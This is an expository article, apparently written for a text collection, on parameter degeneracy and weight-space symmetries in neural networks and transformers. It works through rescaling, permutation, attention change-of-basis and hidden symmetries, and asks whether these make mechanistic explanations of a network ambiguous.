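# Parameter degeneracy and functionally equivalent weights: do they make a neural network's mechanism ambiguous?

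## What does it mean for many sets of weights to compute one function?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The weights are the coordinates of a point in parameter space, which has one axis for each weight. Many points in this space can give the same function. Two weight settings of the same network design are functionally equivalent if they produce the same output on every possible input. Parameter degeneracy is a broader term that covers every direction in which the weights can move while the network's behaviour, or its error, stays the same or nearly so.

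Equivalent weights matter in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its output, in large part by studying its weights. They matter little to someone who only wants the output, such as a translation. If very different weights would have computed the same function, it is unclear how much an explanation of one particular set is worth. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) ranks degeneracy among the central problems for reverse engineering because it obscures what the network computes. This concern combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that different weights can compute the same function, and the second is that one set of weights can support more than one description of what the network does.

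### Layers, neurons and the parts of a transformer

The simplest networks pass their input through a sequence of layers. A hidden neuron computes one of the intermediate values between input and output. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, usually adds a constant (a bias, which also counts as a parameter), and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The classic choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. A neuron's value on a given input is its activation.

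Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a standard layer as a sum:

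new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons of the sort just described, and it processes each token separately. Attention lets one token affect another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws on. The value matrix reads information from those tokens, and the output matrix writes it into the stream of the token that the head is updating. Here, too, different weights can compute the same function, because the value and output matrices affect the output only through their product.

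### Two neurons, three sets of weights

Take a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons, no biases and one output. Neuron A multiplies x by 2 and neuron B multiplies x by −1. The output adds 3 times A's activation to 4 times B's:

y = 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x)

At x = 1, A has activation 2 and B has 0, so y = 6. At x = −2, A has 0 and B has 2, so y = 8. We can swap the neurons, listing B first, while each keeps its own input and output weights. We can then double B's input weight, from −1 to −2, and halve its output weight, from 4 to 2.

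| Version | First neuron (in, out) | Second neuron (in, out) | y at x = 1 | y at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | −1, 4 | 3·2 + 4·0 = 6 | 3·0 + 4·2 = 8 |
| Swapped | −1, 4 | 2, 3 | 4·0 + 3·2 = 6 | 4·2 + 3·0 = 8 |
| Swapped, then rescaled | −2, 2 | 2, 3 | 2·0 + 3·2 = 6 | 2·4 + 3·0 = 8 |

These three versions agree at every input, not just the two above. The swap only changes the order of a sum. The rescaling works because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), so halving the output weight undoes the doubling of the input weight. Any positive factor would work in place of 2, but a negative one would not, since ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). If the neuron has a bias, the bias must be multiplied by the same factor as the input weight. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) treats reordering and rescaling as the two obvious changes that preserve the function of every fully connected ReLU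 network, and notes that some networks allow more.

A swap moves the weights to one other point in parameter space, while rescaling can move them anywhere along a continuous curve, because the scaling factor can be any positive number.

### What a mechanistic explanation tries to provide

Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled binary file back into readable source code. The aim is to find a mechanism, meaning an account of which parts of the network compute which intermediate quantities and how these combine into the output. Researchers often draw a mechanism as a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components such as heads or neurons and whose edges show how information flows between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits an explanation into a "what", an algorithm simpler than the network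 itself, and a "where", the places in the network that carry out the algorithm's steps. For the two-neuron network, the "what" could be to multiply the positive part of x by 6, multiply the size of the negative part by 4, and add the results. The "where" is one neuron for each part.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's weights form a single vector with no obvious division into parts, and that neurons, heads and whole layers do not always match single interpretable computations. They start without a firm notion of what a mechanism is and assume only that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms to the same degree on every input. If it did, they argue, there would be no separable parts to find.

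### Three many-to-one relations

The table above illustrates how many sets of weights can compute one function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reserves its strictest definition of a weight symmetry for this case, in which a transformation of the weights leaves the output unchanged on all possible data.

A looser relation than functional equivalence holds between weights that behave alike on a particular dataset. Suppose the dataset contains only the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Neuron B never fires on these, so changing its output weight from 4 to 100 has no effect on the data, but at x = −2 the output changes from 8 to 200. The two sets of weights are equivalent on the dataset but not functionally equivalent. Researchers who study large models nearly always have only evidence of equivalence on a dataset, because no dataset contains every possible text. In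 their 2024 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues measure the difference with a behavioural loss, the average squared distance between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original over a dataset. For the altered neuron B, this loss is 0 on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and 9,216 when −2 is added. They prefer it to the ordinary training loss because two networks that make errors on different examples can have the same average error, so equal training loss does not guarantee equal outputs even on the training data.

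One fixed set of weights can also have many descriptions. The original two-neuron network also computes 5|x| + x, which gives 5 + 1 = 6 and 10 − 2 = 8 on the two inputs. This formula also follows from the weights, because the output weights (3, 4) are the sum of (2.5, 5), which gives 5|x| when applied to the activations, and (0.5, −1), which gives x. So one researcher can report a detector for positive inputs and a detector for negative inputs, while another reports an absolute-value unit and a copy of the input, both with correct arithmetic and from the same weights.

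Méloux and colleagues found such competing explanations in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, the function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and then exhaustively enumerated candidate explanations. By the field's own causal test, the network perfectly implemented both of the algorithms they tried, each in several places. They also found many subnetworks that computed XOR without error. The enumeration was possible because the networks were tiny.

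However, two different descriptions don't always conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any network has a trivial single-node circuit that computes its whole function. That circuit is correct but useless, and it is compatible with any more detailed account. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

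A trained network has one set of weights, and all of them can be read. Its mechanism is directly ambiguous only if there are rival descriptions of those weights. Other weights that give the same outputs do not by themselves make the mechanism ambiguous, but they might do so indirectly, for instance if interpretability methods gave conflicting answers for equivalent weights. Whether they do is the main question about degeneracy and mechanism.

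Separately trained networks can also differ by learning different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some learned the "Clock", an algorithm known from earlier work, and others learned a new one that the researchers named the "Pizza". The researchers could tell which algorithm each network used by examining its internals.

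### Identifiable, from what and up to what

Suppose a café bill shows £7 for one coffee and one cake, without separate prices. The coffee could cost £3 and the cake £4, or £2 and £5, so the prices are not identifiable from this bill. They become identifiable with the next day's bill, £10 for two coffees and one cake at the same prices, because only £3 for a coffee and £4 for a cake match both bills. Now suppose two friends share a bank card, and a statement lists payments of £3 and £4 without names. The statement determines the two amounts up to the question of who paid which. That remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for the monthly budget, but it does when the friends settle up.

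Identifiability is always relative to some body of evidence and to a set of differences that somebody has decided to count as harmless. Zhao and colleagues define this precisely for weights. A network's weights are identifiable up to a group of symmetries if, whenever two settings of the weights give the same function, some symmetry in the group turns one into the other. Any network that has the same form as the two-neuron network and computes the same function needs one neuron with a positive input weight, whose input and output weights multiply to 6, and one with a negative input weight, whose weights multiply to −4. These networks differ only in the order and scale of their neurons, so the weights are identifiable up to those symmetries. But this same network allowed two descriptions, so identifying the weights does not automatically identify the mechanism.

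A stricter standard for descriptions might settle the question. If a good description should need as few parts as possible on each input, the two detectors are better, because one of them suffices at any x, while the absolute value and the copy are both needed at every input except zero. Méloux and colleagues accordingly define an explanation as identifiable when exactly one explanation is valid under fixed standards of validity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that identifiability never depends on the network alone, but also on the questions researchers ask about the network, the explanations they admit as candidates, the data and the behaviour they want to explain.

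Evidence from inside a network can also help identify its mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, and a one-way chain of units with the same input–output statistics at a fixed delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

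### Ablation

Ablating part of a network means removing or shrinking it, then running the network again to see what changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience. If damage to a brain region impairs a behaviour, that counts as evidence that the region is involved in the behaviour. Much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from ablations, and their results depend on details that are easy to overlook.

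One such detail is what to put in place of the removed part. In the two-neuron network, setting neuron A's activation to zero drops the output at x = 1 from 6 to 0 and leaves the output at x = −2 at 8, so A seems to matter only for the positive input. Replacing A's activation with its mean over the two inputs, which is 1, changes the output at x = 1 to 3 and the output at x = −2 to 11, so A seems to matter for both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is generally an arbitrary value for a model rather than a neutral one, and describes mean ablation and resample ablation (inserting the activation from a different input) as common alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons in pre-trained language models.

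Finding that a part of a network has an effect shows that the part matters, but not what it does, so Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They also point to self-repair, in which later components can partly make up for the loss of an ablated attention head, by amounts that vary across inputs. A small effect may therefore mean that the head does little, or that later components compensated for its loss.

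Researchers can also ablate weights instead of activations, by splitting a weight into a sum of parts and removing some of them. For example, neuron A's output weight of 3 can be written as 3 + 7 − 7. Removing the 7 and the −7 together changes nothing on any input, so both seem unnecessary. But removing only the −7 raises the output at x = 1 from 6 to 20. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) avoids this problem with a stricter test, which counts parts as fully unimportant on an input only if researchers can remove all of them, some of them, or any fraction of each without changing the output.

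## Which changes to the weights leave the function exactly the same?

Reordering and rescaling left the two-neuron network's function unchanged because of how its parts connect, and would do so with any weights. A weight-space symmetry is a rule for changing the weights that preserves the function of any network with a given architecture, or design. Nearly all the symmetries below arise because two weight matrices act one after the other, and the second can undo a change to the first if that change passes intact through whatever lies between them.

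### Neurons

In matrix form, a layer of neurons computes

W_out · σ(W_in · x + b)

where W_in has one row per neuron, W_out has one column per neuron, b holds the biases, and σ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately. Now multiply W_in and b by an invertible matrix G, and replace W_out with W_out·G⁻¹. Each list of weighted sums z becomes Gz. If σ(Gz) = Gσ(z) for every z, then G⁻¹ cancels G and the output stays the same. Zhao and colleagues give a slightly more general form of this rule. To find a layer's symmetries, then, we look for the matrices that pass through σ.

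| Nonlinear function | Matrices G that pass through | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Any function that treats all neurons alike | Permutations, which reorder the neurons | Each activation depends only on that neuron's own sum |
| tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 | Sign flips of any neurons | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| ReLU | Positive rescalings of any neurons | ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0 |
| None (a purely linear layer) | Every invertible matrix | W_out·G⁻¹·G·W_in = W_out·W_in |

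Many language models replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights changes the function a GELU layer computes, because GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, more than twice as large. Flipping the signs of both sets of weights also changes it, because GELU(−1) is about −0.16, not −0.84. Reordering neurons is the only symmetry in the table that a GELU layer keeps.

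A smooth nonlinearity does not always remove rescaling, though. In the SwiGLU layers of Llama-style models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that multiplying the other sum's weights by c and dividing the neuron's output weights by c leaves the function unchanged, because the neuron's value is proportional to that sum.

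### Attention heads

An attention head compares token m with token n by the score (W_Q·x_m)ᵀ(W_K·x_n), where x_m and x_n are the normalised streams of the two tokens and ᵀ marks a transpose. Softmax turns the scores for token m into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the vectors W_V·x_n, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to token m's stream.

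Nothing nonlinear stands between W_V and W_O, because averaging over tokens passes any matrix through. So for any invertible matrix S,

(W_V, W_O) → (S·W_V, W_O·S⁻¹), because W_O·S⁻¹·S·W_V = W_O·W_V.

The query and key matrices meet in a product too, and here the compensating matrix is the inverse of the transpose, S⁻ᵀ:

(W_Q, W_K) → (S·W_Q, S⁻ᵀ·W_K), because (S·W_Q)ᵀ·S⁻ᵀ·W_K = W_Qᵀ·Sᵀ·S⁻ᵀ·W_K = W_Qᵀ·W_K.

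In both cases S changes the coordinate system that a head uses internally. If a head works with 128 internal numbers, any 128 independent mixtures of them would work equally well, as long as both matrices use the same mixtures. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists only rotations for the query–key pair because it applies the same matrix to queries and keys. If the keys get their own compensating matrix, S can be any invertible matrix. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads, like swapping neurons, leaves the function unchanged.

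Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that the query and key biases must change in the same way as their matrices, and that the key bias has no effect. The key bias adds the same number to every score that a given query produces, which doesn't change the softmax output. A value bias is also redundant. The attention weights sum to 1, so it adds a constant that the layer's output bias could supply.

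Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current language models use, takes away most of the query–key freedom. It informs a head of word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that grow with the token's position. The head's internal numbers are grouped in pairs, and each pair turns at its own speed. The score becomes

(W_Q·x_m)ᵀ · R · (W_K·x_n)

where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Now something does stand between the matrices. The change S survives only if SᵀR S⁻ᵀ = R at every distance, so Sᵀ must commute with the rotations (the order of multiplication must not matter). The matrices that do so rotate and scale each pair of coordinates on its own, which leaves two free numbers per pair. For a head of dimension 128 the freedom falls from 128² = 16,384 dimensions to 128.

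Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for almost all weights, two attention layers with RoPE that compute the same function differ only by the order of heads, these pairwise changes for queries and keys, and an invertible matrix for values and outputs. RoPE doesn't restrict that matrix because it acts only on the scores. The older sinusoidal encoding doesn't restrict any of the possible changes, because it only adds a fixed vector to each token before attention begins.

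### The residual stream

The next symmetry involves every layer at once. Let U be a rotation or reflection of the residual stream (U only has to preserve lengths), so its inverse is Uᵀ. If we replace each matrix W that writes into the stream with U·W, and each matrix W that reads from it with W·Uᵀ, the stream h becomes Uh throughout. Each reader still computes W·Uᵀ·U·h = W·h.

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace U. But transformers normalise the stream before each attention block, each MLP and the final output, so U must give the same result whether it is applied before or after normalisation. RMSNorm divides the stream h by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the length of h, and a rotation preserves length. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which a rotation generally changes. For example, subtracting the average from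 the two-coordinate stream (1, 1) leaves (0, 0). Rotating the same stream by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), and subtracting the average then leaves (−0.71, 0.71). LayerNorm therefore only works with rotations that map the direction (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or its opposite. Tran and colleagues note that the full rotation symmetry holds strictly only for RMSNorm networks, and that a LayerNorm network needs reparameterising first.

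The MLP's nonlinear function doesn't prevent a change of basis in the stream if the reading matrix changes as above, because the function then receives exactly the same sums as before. François and Ravera also list this function among the things that prevent a change of basis, which is true if the weights stay fixed.

Normalisation layers usually have a learned gain for each coordinate. If the gains are unequal, a rotated network would need a gain matrix that is no longer diagonal, which the architecture doesn't allow. This can be avoided by multiplying the gains into the reading matrices that follow and setting them all to 1 before rotating. The result is still a weight setting of the same architecture. The exception is a model with tied embeddings, which uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score the next token at the end. Absorbing the final gain into that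 matrix would also change the start of the network, so the rotation needs either two separate matrices or a final gain that is the same for every coordinate.

Some rescalings of the residual stream stay within the architecture, while others require changing it. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by 2 doubles the stream everywhere, and the normalisation divides the factor out (up to the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). If the embeddings are tied, this also doubles the unembedding, so the final gain must be halved. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses a stronger version: for any choice of one positive factor per layer, there is a network with the same function whose stream is scaled by that factor at that layer. But each layer adds its output to an unchanged copy of the old stream. If the factor goes from 1 to 2 at some layer, the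 old stream must double there too, which takes an extra scalar on the copying path that a standard transformer does not have. Mazaheri's rescaled network is a legitimate way to test whether a measurement depends on arbitrary units, but it is generally not in the original network's parameter space, so training the original architecture could not have produced it.

### How much freedom does a real model have?

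The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained and decomposed is convenient for counting. It carries a stream of 768 numbers per token through four layers, each with six attention heads of dimension 128 and 3,072 GELU neurons. It uses RoPE, RMSNorm and tied embeddings. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 and two MLP matrices of 768 × 3,072. These matrices contain 28.3 million weights across the four layers, and the embedding brings the total to about 67 million.

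| Symmetry | Size in this model |
|---|---|
| Value–output change of basis | 24 × 128² = 393,216 dimensions |
| Query–key change of basis | 24 × 128 = 3,072 dimensions (393,216 without RoPE) |
| Rotation of the stream | 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 dimensions, if the final gain allows it |
| Rescaling of neurons | None, because of GELU |
| Order of heads | 6! = 720 per layer |
| Order of neurons | 3072! ≈ 10^9381 per layer |

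The value–output freedom is about 1.4% of the non-embedding weights, and the query–key freedom is about 0.01%. The neurons in all four layers can be ordered in about 10^37,525 ways, but reordering them adds no dimensions because it only produces separate points in weight space.

The share of redundant attention weights falls as the number of heads grows. Morrow considers the usual design, in which H heads split the stream's width E between them, each of dimension E/H. Without RoPE, each head has 2(E/H)² redundant dimensions. All the heads together have 2E²/H, out of 4E² attention weights, so the redundant fraction is 1/(2H), which is a half for one head and a twelfth for six. In the model above, RoPE cuts that twelfth roughly in half, to 4.2% of the attention weights.

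These fractions are small, and Morrow compares them with results from experiments on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have been trained to do the same job. Those experiments suggest that only 10–20% of weights matter, whereas about 90% of attention weights still have an effect after accounting for exact symmetries. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a sparse subnetwork only needs to perform about as well as the original, not compute the same function. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the redundancy in trained networks does not come from the standard symmetries.

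### Orbits

The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the symmetries can turn it into. For the two-neuron network, the orbit lies in a four-dimensional space, with one dimension for each weight, and consists of two separate surfaces. The neuron with the positive input weight comes first on one surface and second on the other. Each surface is two-dimensional because each neuron has its own free scaling factor. No path inside the orbit joins the surfaces, because the first neuron's input weight would have to pass through zero, where the neuron outputs zero for every input and the function changes.

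Rescaling and changes of basis are continuous symmetries and give continuous families of weights, while reordering and sign flips are discrete and give separate copies. Each head's value–output family still has two disconnected pieces, because no continuous path of invertible matrices connects a matrix with positive determinant to one with negative determinant. Extra neurons can connect separate copies. Zhao and colleagues report a theorem that adding one neuron per layer to a minimal tanh network joins its reordered copies into a single connected set. The added paths come from hidden symmetries, which exist only at particular weights.

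All points on an orbit give the same outputs, but training can favour some over others. The loss does not change along the orbit, so the gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest) has no component in that direction. Plain gradient descent in very small steps therefore never moves along the orbit. Morrow points out that the optimisers people actually use, which add momentum and other corrections, can drift along it. Weight decay, which is routinely used to keep shrinking the weights during training, favours points where the weights are small, and so pushes a head's value and output matrices towards comparable sizes. It does not favour any rotation of the head's coordinates over another, because rotations leave the sizes of both matrices unchanged. Rotations make up 8,128 of a 128-dimensional head's 16,384 value–output dimensions.

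Trained models seem to end up near balance. Kim found that, in eight public models, scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to equalise the paired matrices in their heads. Some compression methods deliberately make larger moves along an orbit. They even out the ranges of weights in neighbouring layers, or rotate the internal coordinates before deleting some of them, and the function stays the same until the deletion. Kim's main result is that gradient-based rankings of heads change along the orbit, even though the outputs don't.

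### Lining up separately trained networks

Two training runs might produce nearly the same neurons in a different order, and a direct comparison of the weights would then show little resemblance. Averaging the weights could also change the function. If we average the original two-neuron network with its swapped copy, both neurons get an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 3.5. The averaged network outputs 3.5 at x = 1, where the original and its copy both output 6, and 0 at x = −2, where they both output 8.

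Around 2018, researchers found that independently trained networks are often joined by a curved path in parameter space along which the loss stays low, which they called mode connectivity. Requiring the path to be straight is a much stricter condition. The standard measure is the loss barrier, the most by which the loss along the straight path exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the barrier would mostly vanish if the neurons of one network were first reordered to match the other's. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2023) proposed finding the order by matching neurons' activations, by matching their weights, or by searching for the order that gives the lowest loss halfway along the path. Suitable orderings did produce low-loss straight paths. Zhao and colleagues cite complementary evidence that networks designed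 to have no reordering or rescaling symmetry are easier to connect by low-loss straight paths without any alignment.

The symmetries do not explain every low-loss path between trained networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe a theorem that all the best solutions of a sufficiently oversized network with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, form one connected set. They attribute such connected valleys to rescaling and permutation symmetries. Permutations alone cannot connect solutions, since they only produce separate copies, and rescaling connects only networks with the same function. Two training runs normally end in networks with different functions, so a low-loss path between them has to pass through networks that the symmetries do not produce.

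In transformers, the weights of the heads and the residual stream can also change continuously without changing the function, so matching two models takes more than reordering neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rotates the stream and reorders both neurons and heads. To pair up the heads of two models, it compares the products of their query and key matrices and of their value and output matrices, since these do not depend on each head's internal coordinates. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that contain many alternative MLPs and use only some of them for each token.

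Tran and colleagues tested six-layer models in which they had reset and retrained only the first attention layer. Putting the heads in the right order still left 62–91% of the original loss barrier, depending on the dataset and the position encoding. Also aligning the coordinates inside each head reduced it to 7–12%. The continuous freedom accounts for only a small share of the weights, but ignoring it can make two similar layers look unrelated.

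When they reset and retrained the whole model, however, they found low-barrier straight lines only on small datasets. They found none on the image dataset ImageNet or on three larger text datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), despite trying many head orders and random seeds. Such lines may still exist because, as they note, nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a whole deep model or a way to certify that a given alignment is the best one.

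*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that aligning two networks by matching their weights can leave a visible loss barrier between them, because the matching doesn't take the loss into account. The paper's method lowers the barrier by adjusting the alignment to directly reduce the loss along the line between the networks. A low barrier obtained this way is weaker evidence that the networks had learned similar parts, because the method optimizes for a low barrier. A low barrier also concerns only the loss, and networks with equal loss can still compute different functions.

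## Does the function fix the weights once those changes are set aside?

The two-neuron network's function fixes its weights, except for the order and scale of its neurons. Other networks can have a hidden symmetry, where different weights compute the same function even though no standard symmetry relates them.

Some hidden symmetries are easy to construct. If all of a neuron's output weights are zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the function. If two neurons have the same input weights and bias, only the sum of their output weights matters, so output weights of 3 and 4 give the same function as 5 and 2. Any theorem about identifiable weights therefore has to exclude some weight settings, and its practical value depends on how many it excludes.

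### Networks of tanh neurons

Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons meets two conditions, no smaller network computes the same function, and any network of the same size that computes it differs only in the order of its neurons and in sign flips. Each hidden neuron must have at least one nonzero input weight and one nonzero output weight, and no two can have input weights and biases that are equal or exact opposites. Albertini and Sontag proved a similar result for recurrent networks in their 1993 paper *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*. In 1994 Fefferman extended the result to tanh networks of any depth. If the weights avoid certain coincidences, such as two biases in one layer with the same absolute value, the function also determines the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

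The idea of the proof is simplest with one input and one hidden layer:

f(x) = c₁·tanh(a₁x + b₁) + … + cₙ·tanh(aₙx + bₙ) + d

Sign flips can make every a positive. The weights then follow in five steps.

1. Feed the network complex numbers. On real inputs tanh stays between −1 and 1, but at the imaginary numbers ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on it becomes infinite.
2. Each neuron therefore becomes infinite at a column of points above and below the real number −b/a. The nearest of these points lie at a distance of π/(2a) from the real line. For tanh(2x − 6), the column stands at x = 3 and its nearest points are about 0.79 away.
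3. The function is so smooth that its values at real inputs determine its values at complex ones. Two networks that agree on every real input must therefore become infinite at the same points.
4. In any column, take the point nearest the real line. Its position gives a and b, and the strength of the blow-up there, which is c/a, gives c. If several neurons share a column, this point comes from the neuron with the largest a.
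5. Subtract that neuron from the function and repeat until only the constant d remains.

Fefferman's proof for deeper networks also relies on these infinite points. The inputs to the second layer grow without limit near a point where a first-layer neuron becomes infinite, so infinitely many of the second layer's own infinite points cluster around that point. The proof uses this clustering to identify which layer each point comes from.

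### Finding ReLU weights from the bends

This argument fails for ReLU. A tanh network's function on any short interval determines the function everywhere, but a ReLU network can output zero across a large region and do something complicated next to it. A ReLU network's function is linear within each of a set of regions of input space and bends at the borders between them. Each bend occurs where some neuron switches on or off, so the bends provide the evidence about individual neurons.

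In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, the neuron ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) bends the function along the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. The position of this line determines w₁, w₂ and b up to a common factor, and the change of slope across it determines the output weight multiplied by the length of (w₁, w₂). Rescaling makes the size of the common factor irrelevant, so only its sign is still unknown. The sign determines on which side of the line the neuron is active.

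Neurons in the second layer have bent borders. Take

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 1)

The outer neuron switches on along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both positive, x₁ = 1 when x₂ is negative, and x₂ = ½ when x₁ is negative. This border bends at (1, 0) and (0, ½), where it meets the borders of the two inner neurons. The bends show that the outer neuron is in the later layer, and their size gives its weights. At (1, 0), the line's coefficients change from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The difference, (0, 2), is the second inner neuron's input weights, (0, 1), multiplied by the connecting weight 2.

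Rolnick and Kording's *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* gives an algorithm based on this geometry. The algorithm requires every neuron's border to cross the border of every neuron in the next layer, and the bends at these crossings to be visible in the output. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) point out in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that the result compares a network only with others that meet the same conditions, so it does not rule out a network that breaks them and computes the same function.

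A second problem is the missing sign. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two networks with three hidden neurons each that meet the conditions and compute the same function:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

f(x) = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

At (3, 3) both networks give −2, and at (0, 0) both give −6. Every neuron is on exactly where its counterpart is off. For example, a neuron that is on when x₁ + x₂ is above 2 in one network corresponds to a neuron that is on when x₁ + x₂ is below 2 in the other. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, reversing a neuron by replacing z with −z changes the function by a linear term. Here the three linear terms add up to a constant, which the final bias absorbs. GELU satisfies the same identity (0.84 − (−0.16) = 1 at z = 1), so the same reversal is possible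 in the GELU layers of language models.

The reversal requires the input weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) to sum to exactly zero, and a small change to one of them usually breaks it. Ramakrishnan proves that the only other hidden symmetries in networks with one hidden layer come from neurons with zero output weights, neurons with zero input weights, and neurons whose input weights and biases are positive multiples of each other. So for almost all weight settings of a shallow ReLU network, the function fixes the weights up to order and scale.

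### How hidden symmetries arise in deeper networks

With two or more hidden layers, hidden symmetries can occur even without an exact coincidence among the weights. Some persist when all the weights change slightly, so the networks that have them fill whole regions of parameter space.

The simplest case is a neuron that never switches on. Activations from a ReLU layer are never negative, so if h₁ and h₂ are two of them, the next-layer neuron ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) outputs zero on every input. Its input weights can change somewhat, and its output weights can change to anything, without affecting the function. The neuron ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) is always on, so it acts as a linear unit. If we raise its bias by 1 and lower the next layer's biases by its output weights, the function stays the same. We can also mix the input weights of two such neurons in one layer and compensate in their output weights,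 as with the value and output matrices of an attention head.

A later layer can also erase a bend. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) equals ReLU(x − 1). The inner neuron switches on at x = 0, but the outer neuron stays off until x = 1, so the output has no bend at 0. The inner neuron can switch on earlier if the outer bias compensates, so ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5) is the same function. With the right outer bias, the inner threshold can lie anywhere up to 1. The inner neuron detects positive x in the first network and x above −0.5 in the second, and the function gives no reason to prefer either description. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that this freedom exists when every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, no positive weights from the others, and no positive bias.

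*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes further cases in which different weights give the same function. If two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect. If a neuron's inputs all lie in a flat slice of their space, the neuron's on/off boundary can rotate around the part of it that meets that slice without changing the function.

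Exact coincidences can even make it unclear which layer a bend comes from. Grillo and Montúfar construct several networks for the function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), including these two, which have the same architecture:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) |
| Second layer | g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1), g₂ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) | g₁ = ReLU(½h₁ − ½h₂ − ½), g₂ = ReLU(½h₁ − 1½h₂ − ½) |
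| Output | g₂ − g₁ | g₂ − g₁ |
| Output at (3, ½) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

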